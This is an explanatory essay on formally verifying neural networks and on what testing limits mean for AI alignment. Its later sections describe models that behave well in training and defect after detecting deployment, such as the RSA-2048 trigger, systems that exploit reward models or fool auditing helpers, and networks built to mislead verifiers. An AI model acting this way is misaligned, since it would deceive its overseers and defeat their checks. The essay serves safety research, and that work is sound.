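A neuron is undecided if the bounds allow it to be on for some inputs in the set and off for others. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so k of them can require 2^k cases, or about 10^15 when k is 50.

A verifier can often check far fewer cases. Suppose a network adds up k copies of f, each with its own input between 0 and 2. All 2^k combinations of on and off occur, but a verifier that bounds each copy separately needs only 2k cases, and one that uses the linear bounds above needs no split. Either way, the proof covers many linear regions without listing them.

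In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied a method that avoids most splits to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations of on and off neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and fixes the violations one by one. It only occasionally has to assume that a neuron is on or off, and it backtracks if the assumption leads to a contradiction. Among other things, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

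They also state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No method can therefore be fast for every network unless P = NP. The problem is hard because networks can encode logical formulas, as in Stargalla and colleagues' proofs about counting regions. The competition includes 100 networks that encode formulas with up to 100 variables.

This result concerns the hardest networks and properties. A typical trained network may still be easy to verify around a typical image, and designers can train networks to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed another of the competition's benchmarks, trained six image classifiers with verification in mind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it settled 95% of the 60,000 problems. Some of these were trivial, because an image that the network already mislabels is its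 own counterexample. The unsettled share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks, so the exponential worst case occurs in practice, but for a minority of images.

### What verifiers can now do

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the competition's main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks the year before. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems, or about 94%, by finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

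The 94% figure depends on the choice of benchmarks and doesn't mean that verifiers can handle 94% of networks. The entrants voted on which benchmarks belonged in the main track. Nearly a third of the problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The network with 138 million parameters, an ImageNet classifier, accounts for 18 problems, and in some of these only a single pixel may change. But several benchmarks leave out problems that a simple method can solve, which makes them harder than a random selection would be.

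Proofs have the widest scope when the input has few dimensions. In a benchmark of nine control tasks, whose state consists of two to six numbers, a proof covers the entire bounded state space. For photographs, verifiers still work on small neighbourhoods of individual images.

The usual summary for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a proof that the label stays the same throughout the budget. Ladner and colleagues describe Kaulen's classifiers as state of the art. The better of his two networks in each setting gave these results:

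| Images and L∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

(TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes, with 64 pixels a side.)

At 8/255, the certified figure is half of the 71.07% that Peng and colleagues' network reaches under attack. Even if every unsettled image turned out to be robust, the true robust accuracy of Kaulen's network would be below 37%, so loose proofs do not explain the difference. That network is less robust, and less accurate on unaltered images, probably because training for tight bounds restricts what it can learn. Designers currently have to choose between a provable robust accuracy of about 35% and one of about 71% that better attacks might lower.

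### Networks with a built-in limit

Another approach limits the network's sensitivity by design. As explained earlier, a known Lipschitz constant turns the gap between the two highest scores into a radius within which the label can't change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that such a certificate takes no more computation than one ordinary run of the network. To keep the product of the layers' constants small, designers build each layer to have a constant of at most 1.

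*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Its ImageNet networks have one to two billion parameters, far more than any network in the verification competition. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at an L2 radius of 1, and state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10. The certificate doesn't get harder to compute as the number of undecided neurons grows, because the calculation doesn't involve them.

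### Certifying an average over noise

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed, needs no knowledge of the network's interior. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. g gives an image x the label that f gives most often to copies of x with random noise added. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat", where p is more than one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then labels every image within an L2 distance of

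R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x "cat" as well. As before, Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof considers what happens when an attacker adds a change δ to x. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ, and some copies may lose the label "cat". Of all the classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the cat side, this boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to it by the length of δ, and the share that is still labelled "cat" is

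Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This probability is more than one half when δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any f.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, about 1.16, which is more than twice the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. The guarantee is much weaker for L∞ changes. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by the same amount gives an L2 length √3,072 times that amount, so a radius of 1.16 covers only about 0.021 per coordinate, less than the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. To cover that budget at this noise level, p would need to be about 0.99975. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is the largest anyone can certify from p alone, so a better L∞ certificate needs more information about f or a different kind of noise.

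Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it:

1. Label 100 noisy copies of the image with f and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Label 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the guessed label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius that the formula gives for the bound. Otherwise, give no answer.

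The number of samples limits the radius the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, that radius is at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. A million copies would raise the 1.9 to only about 2.2.

The certificate applies to g and not to the original classifier f, which may well have an adversarial example very close to x. Random noise can therefore certify g even though Sutton and colleagues found that 2,000 random changes usually miss errors that an attack finds at once. If such errors make up a tiny share of the noisy copies, random tests will miss them, but they also have almost no effect on which label is the most common. Averaging over noise also limits how quickly p can change as x moves. This limit follows from g's definition, while an ordinary network would need a separate proof of one.

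Each certificate is a proof with a stated risk of error. At 99.9% confidence, that risk is at most one in a thousand, so 10,000 certificates could include ten false ones on average. Using g in practice also requires sampling, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit this by finding an image for which two labels are almost equally common, so that the method often gives no answer.

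Noise also lowers accuracy, because f has to recognise very noisy images. In their 2019 experiments on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. Certified accuracy was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Later versions first remove the noise with a diffusion model. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 56% at 1.5. These are among the highest published figures for ImageNet, but a radius of 0.5 is small for images with 150,528 coordinates. A change of that size, spread evenly, shifts each colour value by a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, while the usual L∞ limit allows four steps.

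### Listing all the safe inputs

A single counterexample doesn't show whether a network fails in one small corner of the input set or in most of it. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore pose the problem of listing all the regions where the property holds, which would also show designers where to retrain. Producing this list is #P-hard, because adding up the sizes of the regions would give their total size, which is itself #P-hard to compute. An exact method can repeatedly split the input set in half until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but it has to solve a verification problem for every part. For one small network with two inputs, this took almost four hours.

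Their alternative, ε-ProVe, replaces each of those proofs with 3,500 random tests. It lists a part as safe if every test is safe, and as unsafe if every test fails. If the results are mixed, it cuts the part in half and tests each half, down to a minimum size. A part in which more than 0.5% of the volume is unsafe would pass with a probability of at most 0.995^3500, or about two in a hundred million. Even with 10,000 parts on the safe list, the method therefore gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of each one is safe. On the two-input network, it took 0.4 seconds and listed 78.5% of the inputs as safe, while the exact figure is 79.1%.

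Unlike smoothing, ε-ProVe samples the network that will be used, so it can't rule out failures in the remaining 0.5%. It also guarantees finding a certain share of the safe area, but that share shrinks quickly as the number of inputs, d, grows. If the safe area consists of boxes at least 100 times as wide as the minimum size in every direction, the method is guaranteed to find 0.98^d of it. That is 96% with two inputs, 64% with the 22 inputs of a robot-navigation network from the paper's experiments, and practically nothing with 3,072.

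### Language models

Verification of language models is at a much earlier stage. In the competition's text benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons sorts the lists into two classes. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each sentence is reworded in several ways, and the verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right class everywhere in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the versions.

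Such a proof covers infinitely many points, most of which probably correspond to no sentence. It doesn't cover rewordings outside the box or verify the language model that produces the numbers. The competition also includes two small image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind most large language models. They have fewer than 80,000 parameters and a simplified structure, and the budget is only 1/255. Lipschitz certificates face a different obstacle. Standard layers generally have a Lipschitz constant, but *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that attention layers, the central component of transformers, are an exception.

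Some research addresses larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on steps towards verifying large GPT models, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks probabilistic statements about a model's outputs over a limited number of steps. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a large language model's text output.

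### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies only to the inputs in its stated set. Certified accuracy of 66% on CIFAR-10 means that proofs exist for neighbourhoods of 66% of the test images, and shifting an image sideways by one pixel can take it out of its neighbourhood. Designers can define other sets. One benchmark covers the images that a camera would record as it moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another covers every distorted digit that a generative network can produce from a range of settings, so the guarantee's value depends on how accurately the network reproduces real distortions.

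Smoothing and Lipschitz networks can provide a certificate for each new image as it arrives. The certificate shows that the label stays the same within a certain radius of the image, but the label may still be wrong. If an attacker changes a picture of a truck by more than the certified radius, the network may label the result "cat" and correctly certify that label for a neighbourhood of the altered picture. *Position* (2025), a paper about certificates in security, argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

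A proof also requires a precise statement of the property. For ACAS Xu, "far enough away" is a condition on a few numbers. No such condition defines which pictures show a cat, so image verifiers only prove that the network's label stays constant near labelled examples. Claims that nobody can certify an AI system's alignment are partly based on the same difficulty.

Verifiers can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for an early prototype. Some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to catch such mistakes. The organisers hope eventually to require every claimed proof to be in a form that another program can check.

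A correct proof may still not hold for the network as it actually runs, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. If a computer adds 1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it typically returns 0, while subtracting first gives 1, so a network's output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds its terms. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted an exact verifier's robustness claims. The 2026 competition specified the software that checks counterexamples, which makes its results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still give different results on other systems.

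For an honestly trained network, rounding should matter mainly when two scores are almost tied, and a verifier can require a safety margin. A dishonest designer can make the effect much larger. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, which misled every verifier tested. The paper argues that guaranteeing a network's output as it actually runs takes significantly more computation than doing so in exact arithmetic.

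## What follows for the alignment of AI systems

Proofs and tests of image classifiers concern labels. To apply the argument to language models, and to agents that act by themselves (for example by writing and running code), we also have to assume that something leads the system to the inputs on which it fails, and that a single failure matters. An attacker, a search that optimises against a learned judge, or a change in circumstances could lead the system to those inputs. And we have to either define "close" for text and actions or replace premise 1, that almost every input has an error close by.

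### Errors that need not be close

The L2 and L∞ norms have no natural counterpart for sentences, so the theorems about spheres and cubes do not carry over to text. A photograph can change by a fraction of a colour step, but the smallest change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a character, and a single "not" can reverse the right answer. Language models turn text into lists of numbers, but most such lists correspond to no text. Closeness in meaning would be a more useful measure, but nobody has a formula for it. Two requests would be close if the same reply suited both, and two situations would be close for an agent if they called for the same action.

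However, the argument requires only that some inputs make the model fail and that some person or process finds them. These inputs need not be close to ordinary ones, since someone who wants a harmful answer from a language model can type anything.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave et al., 2023) describes a program trained to beat the Go program KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by steering games into legal positions that KataGo misjudged. The same exploit worked on two other Go programs. Having KataGo search further ahead before each move made it harder to exploit, but attacks still worked when it searched far more deeply than superhuman play requires.

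Gleave and colleagues chose Go because they expected programs designed to withstand an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit. The result is good evidence that superhuman average performance does not by itself remove exploitable errors. It is weaker evidence about general systems, because Go is a narrow task and KataGo was known to struggle with positions that require careful counting. For language models, Gleave and colleagues cite *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), in which a model remained exploitable after considerable adversarial training.

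In 2023 Gleave and colleagues guessed that adversarial robustness had a 20% chance of being solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of being solved afterwards, and a 35% chance of never being solved. They set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

### When a single failure matters

Ziegler and colleagues separate low-stakes alignment, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes alignment, where designers must avoid worst-case failures. A chatbot that recommends films is low-stakes, while an agent that can delete a hospital's records is high-stakes. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits this division mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Besides avoiding worst-case failures, the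 other half of the problem is that people often find it hard to tell whether an action was good, even when they can examine it.

Experts may disagree about whether an agent's plan is safe, whereas anyone can see whether a picture shows a cat. Alignment is harder in this respect, which limits the comparison with images, although Salvatore and colleagues regard adversarial examples as a warm-up for alignment.

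In another respect, the problem may be easier for alignment than for image classification. Evan Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, follows Christiano in requiring only that a system always behave acceptably. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. A system that meets this requirement and performs well on average should be good enough. Christiano's definition also requires that always behaving acceptably not make the original task much harder. An image classifier has to choose between "cat" and "dog" even when a picture is close to the boundary, but an agent can stop and ask, so its designers can leave a wide margin around the unacceptable actions and accept some unnecessary caution.

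Hubinger also considers how much safety a clean training record provides. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all of m training steps and will take n steps in use. Each step has the same unknown probability of unacceptable behaviour, independently of the others, and at the outset every value of that probability is equally likely. The chance of at least one unacceptable action in use is then

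n / (m + n + 1)

After a million acceptable training steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 steps in use, 50% over a million and 99.9% over a billion. Someone with good reason to think that the probability of failure per step is zero or tiny would start from a different assumption and get lower figures. But the calculation shows why a training record that is short compared with a system's use gives little assurance when even one failure is unacceptable.

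It also assumes that inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Hubinger doubts that designers can ensure this, particularly if the model searches for differences between the two. It may be able to detect that training is over from something as simple as the date.

### Training against inputs nobody can write down

The hardest case for testing is a model that behaves well in training because it has learned that this keeps its goals from being changed, and behaves differently once it detects a sign that it has been deployed. Hubinger repeats Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model would pass every test because nobody has published the factors, so testers cannot write such an input, although the model could recognise one with a single multiplication.

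The example works with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. Testers usually miss errors because there are too many inputs to try, but here they could know exactly what kind of input to test and still be unable to produce one. The example doesn't show that training would produce such a model. The possibility is most worrying when the trainer is dishonest, given Goldwasser and colleagues' result on hidden behaviour in classifiers.

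Christiano suggests letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. The adversary may describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", but not "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because the second description assumes the failure it is supposed to find, and no model could be safe against it. Hubinger would also allow broader descriptions, and would score each one by multiplying the chance that it applies in use by the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. Training then penalises the model for high scores.

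This approach would extend adversarial training to inputs that designers cannot construct. But it requires estimating how the model would behave in situations it has never met, which means understanding its internal workings well enough to detect any attempt at deception. Hubinger proposes that a stronger overseer built from the model itself make this estimate, with people involved at least at first. The overseer could then go wrong along with the model. Hubinger discusses using an older, trusted version to prevent this, and presents the scheme as a research agenda.

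### Searching against a learned judge

Training can exploit a network's errors even without an attacker or a deceptive model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict how people would rate an answer. They adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, this process favours those answers too.

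Suppose a judge scores answers whose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores are exactly right, except that each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 10 extra points. If a system generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest score, usually none of them has the extra points, and the average true quality of its choice is about 2.3. If it generates 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer has the extra points, and such an answer almost always gets the highest score. The average true quality of the choice therefore falls to about 1.4, even though the system had ten times as many answers to choose from.

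Salvatore and colleagues found noise images that show how large such errors can be in CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description like "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25, but the images they found by searching from noise scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom". An image generator trained only to raise CLIP's score could therefore score higher by producing static than by producing pictures of bedrooms.

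Researchers have found the same problem in reward models. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on how over-optimisation of a reward model changes with scale. It also cites a proof by Kwa and colleagues that a common safeguard, penalising the main model for moving too far from its starting point, does not solve the problem if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough.

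Gleave and colleagues call any network that helps to train or check another a helper. They rated several approaches to alignment by how able the main system would be to exploit its helper, and how strongly training would push it to do so:

| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the main system's outputs | Medium | High | High |
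| Assistant to human overseers whose feedback trains the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Part of a scheme in which the main system copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Copy of a human imitator, consulted repeatedly to produce better answers | High | Low | Medium |
| Tool for auditing the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective, as Gleave and colleagues say, but the reasons for them are clear. Copying demonstrations carries less risk because the main system gains nothing by fooling a judge, though it tends to limit the system to roughly human ability. An audit puts no direct pressure on the main system to fool it. Some pressure returns if designers use the results to decide which training runs to stop or change, because the surviving systems are then partly those that the audit failed to catch. People can correct a reward model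 during training, provided they find its errors faster than the main system does.

Gleave and colleagues worry more about vulnerabilities in helper systems than in the main system, because an aligned system that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, while errors in a helper can shape what the main system learns to do. They favour research on training methods that work even when the helpers are vulnerable, partly because many attempts to make networks robust have had modest results.

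### Does an agent look for its own errors?

Some alignment researchers reply that a judge needs to be free of errors only if something searches for its errors, and that a well-designed agent would not. They contrast an agent whose goal is a high rating for its code with one whose goal is code that works. The first fully achieves its goal if its plan fools the rater. The second may also misjudge a plan, but it fails at its goal if the plan only looks good. If it can think about its own thinking, it therefore has a reason to avoid lines of thought that would mislead it.

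An agent that uses the judge in the example above to pick the best of three plans would encounter a one-in-a-thousand error only about 0.3% of the time. People choose among a few plans every day with imperfect judgement and seldom come to great harm. On this view, an agent's values can be imprecise without leading to disaster, because the agent uses them to choose among plans and does not search for the input that makes them respond most strongly.

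The reply is persuasive about the agent's own planning, but that is only one way of reaching bad inputs. It depends on training having already produced an agent that cares about working code, and training with a reward model may teach the agent to care about ratings instead. Proponents of the reply say that it concerns how a trained agent makes decisions, not the use of ratings in training. The reply also offers no protection from outsiders who search for inputs that mislead the agent, and an agent with the wrong values would protect them just as carefully.

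### What finite testing leaves open

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from the limits of testing. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he summarises his academic paper on the subject and calls alignment "a fool's errand". He argues that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions that a language model might have learned. Some of these behave well in every test and badly afterwards, so he concludes that researchers cannot establish that a model has learned one that will keep behaving well.

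This strict reading of premise 4 is also true of ordinary software. It establishes only that tests do not prove alignment, and a model may be aligned even if nobody can prove it. The argument is stronger for AI than for ordinary software only if there is a particular reason to expect behaviour to change after testing, such as an attacker, new circumstances or a model that can tell when it is being tested. The argument from finite observations also leaves out proofs that use a network's weights, such as those for the ACAS Xu networks.

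If two networks have fixed weights and exact arithmetic and agree on every possible input, they cannot differ in alignment when conditions change, because new conditions affect a network only through its inputs. Further training or different rounding could make them behave differently. Networks can agree on all their training data and differ on other inputs, but evidence of this does not show that networks could differ in alignment while agreeing on every possible input.

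### Agarwal's trilemma

In a preprint, Agarwal tries to turn these limits into a theorem about certification procedures, which label an AI system "aligned" or "unaligned". A procedure is sound if it never certifies an unaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal claims that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three.

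One of Agarwal's two supporting arguments uses known hardness results. Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable for the linear properties of all ReLU networks. This part is solid, but Agarwal extends it to every non-trivial property, which is too broad. For example, "the output is positive when every input is zero" is non-trivial, because some networks have this property and others do not, but running the network once is enough to check it.

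For more powerful systems, Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide a non-trivial property of what other programs compute and be right about every one of them. The theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not such systems, because they have a limited context window and finite numerical precision.

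The other argument is that a tractable procedure can test only finitely many inputs, and some misaligned system gives the same outputs as an aligned one on all of them. The procedure must then classify both systems the same way, and one classification will be wrong. This holds if the procedure uses only outputs, but Agarwal defines a procedure as taking the system itself as input, so it can also use the weights.

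In the preprint's example, each system has a threshold θ, receives a number x between 0 and 1, and returns 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 give the same results for a system with θ = 0.04 as for one with θ = 0.06. But a tester who can read θ needs no tests, and even one who sees only outputs can try x = 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. Agarwal derives a larger gap by choosing the line between aligned and misaligned systems after the tests are fixed, but a real tester would know the standard beforehand.

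If P were equal to NP, a fast procedure could read a ReLU network's weights and correctly decide whether the network satisfies any given linear property. The argument about evidence would then fail for these properties, although Agarwal says it would survive. The two theorems, that a sound and complete procedure is not tractable and that a sound and tractable procedure is not complete, are also equivalent, since both mean that no procedure is sound, complete and tractable. For procedures that can read weights, the trilemma therefore rests on the older hardness results.

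The preprint also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. Interval bounds proved this for parts covering up to 49% of the square, but were inconclusive for parts covering 64% or more. Agarwal interprets this as an example of the gap that the theorem predicts. But the 32 hidden neurons divide the input plane into at most 529 regions, each of which a computer could check exactly, so the experiment shows only that plain interval bounds are loose. The network also got only 95% of a grid of test points right, so the property may not hold across the whole square.

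The hardness results rule out a certifier that works for every network. But a designer needs a proof for only one network, and can train that network to be easy to verify, as Kaulen did with image classifiers. A procedure that rejects most aligned systems would still be valuable if it accepted one that people wanted to use. The larger problem for alignment is that Agarwal assumes a mathematically defined alignment score, and nobody has a satisfactory one for a language model's conduct.

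The preprint's practical advice does not depend on the trilemma. Agarwal wants every safety claim to state which inputs and property it covers, how often it may be wrong, and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its internal test set, and the result does not guarantee how the model will respond to other requests.

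### Layered safeguards and average-case assurance

If no single technique can guarantee safety, developers can combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes how the AI safety community has increasingly adopted this approach. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users send, monitor what the model does and require a person's approval for certain actions.

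How much it helps to combine safeguards depends on whether they fail together, a question Dung and Mai raise. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous case in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss only one case in a million, but if they all miss the same cases, the combination still misses one in 100.

In Stevinson and colleagues' experiments with small networks, attacks on one network nearly always worked on another that had arranged its features in the same way. This gives some reason to expect that a filter and a monitor built from similar language models would share errors too. A rule that stops an agent from reaching the payment system is less likely to fail on the same inputs as a language model, because it works in a completely different way.

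The calculation is also less reliable when an attacker is searching for failures. One in a million is the rate for dangerous cases that arise without regard to the safeguards, but an attacker looks for cases that pass all three and can reuse any they find. Extra layers still make the search longer and give developers more chances to notice it, but they don't guarantee that it will fail.

Average-case assurance works best where people can notice a failure and repair the damage. Hubinger finds that the guarantee becomes much better if a system's overseers can deal with one unacceptable action, though not with several. In the earlier calculation, with a million acceptable training steps and 10,000 steps in use, the chance of at least one failure was about 1%. On the same assumptions, the chance of two or more is about 0.01%. In this model, backups, spending limits and the ability to switch an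 agent off could therefore reduce the risk of disaster a hundredfold without changing the agent's decision boundaries.

This benefit depends on having time to respond between failures. If thousands of copies of a model receive the same misleading input, they may all fail at once.
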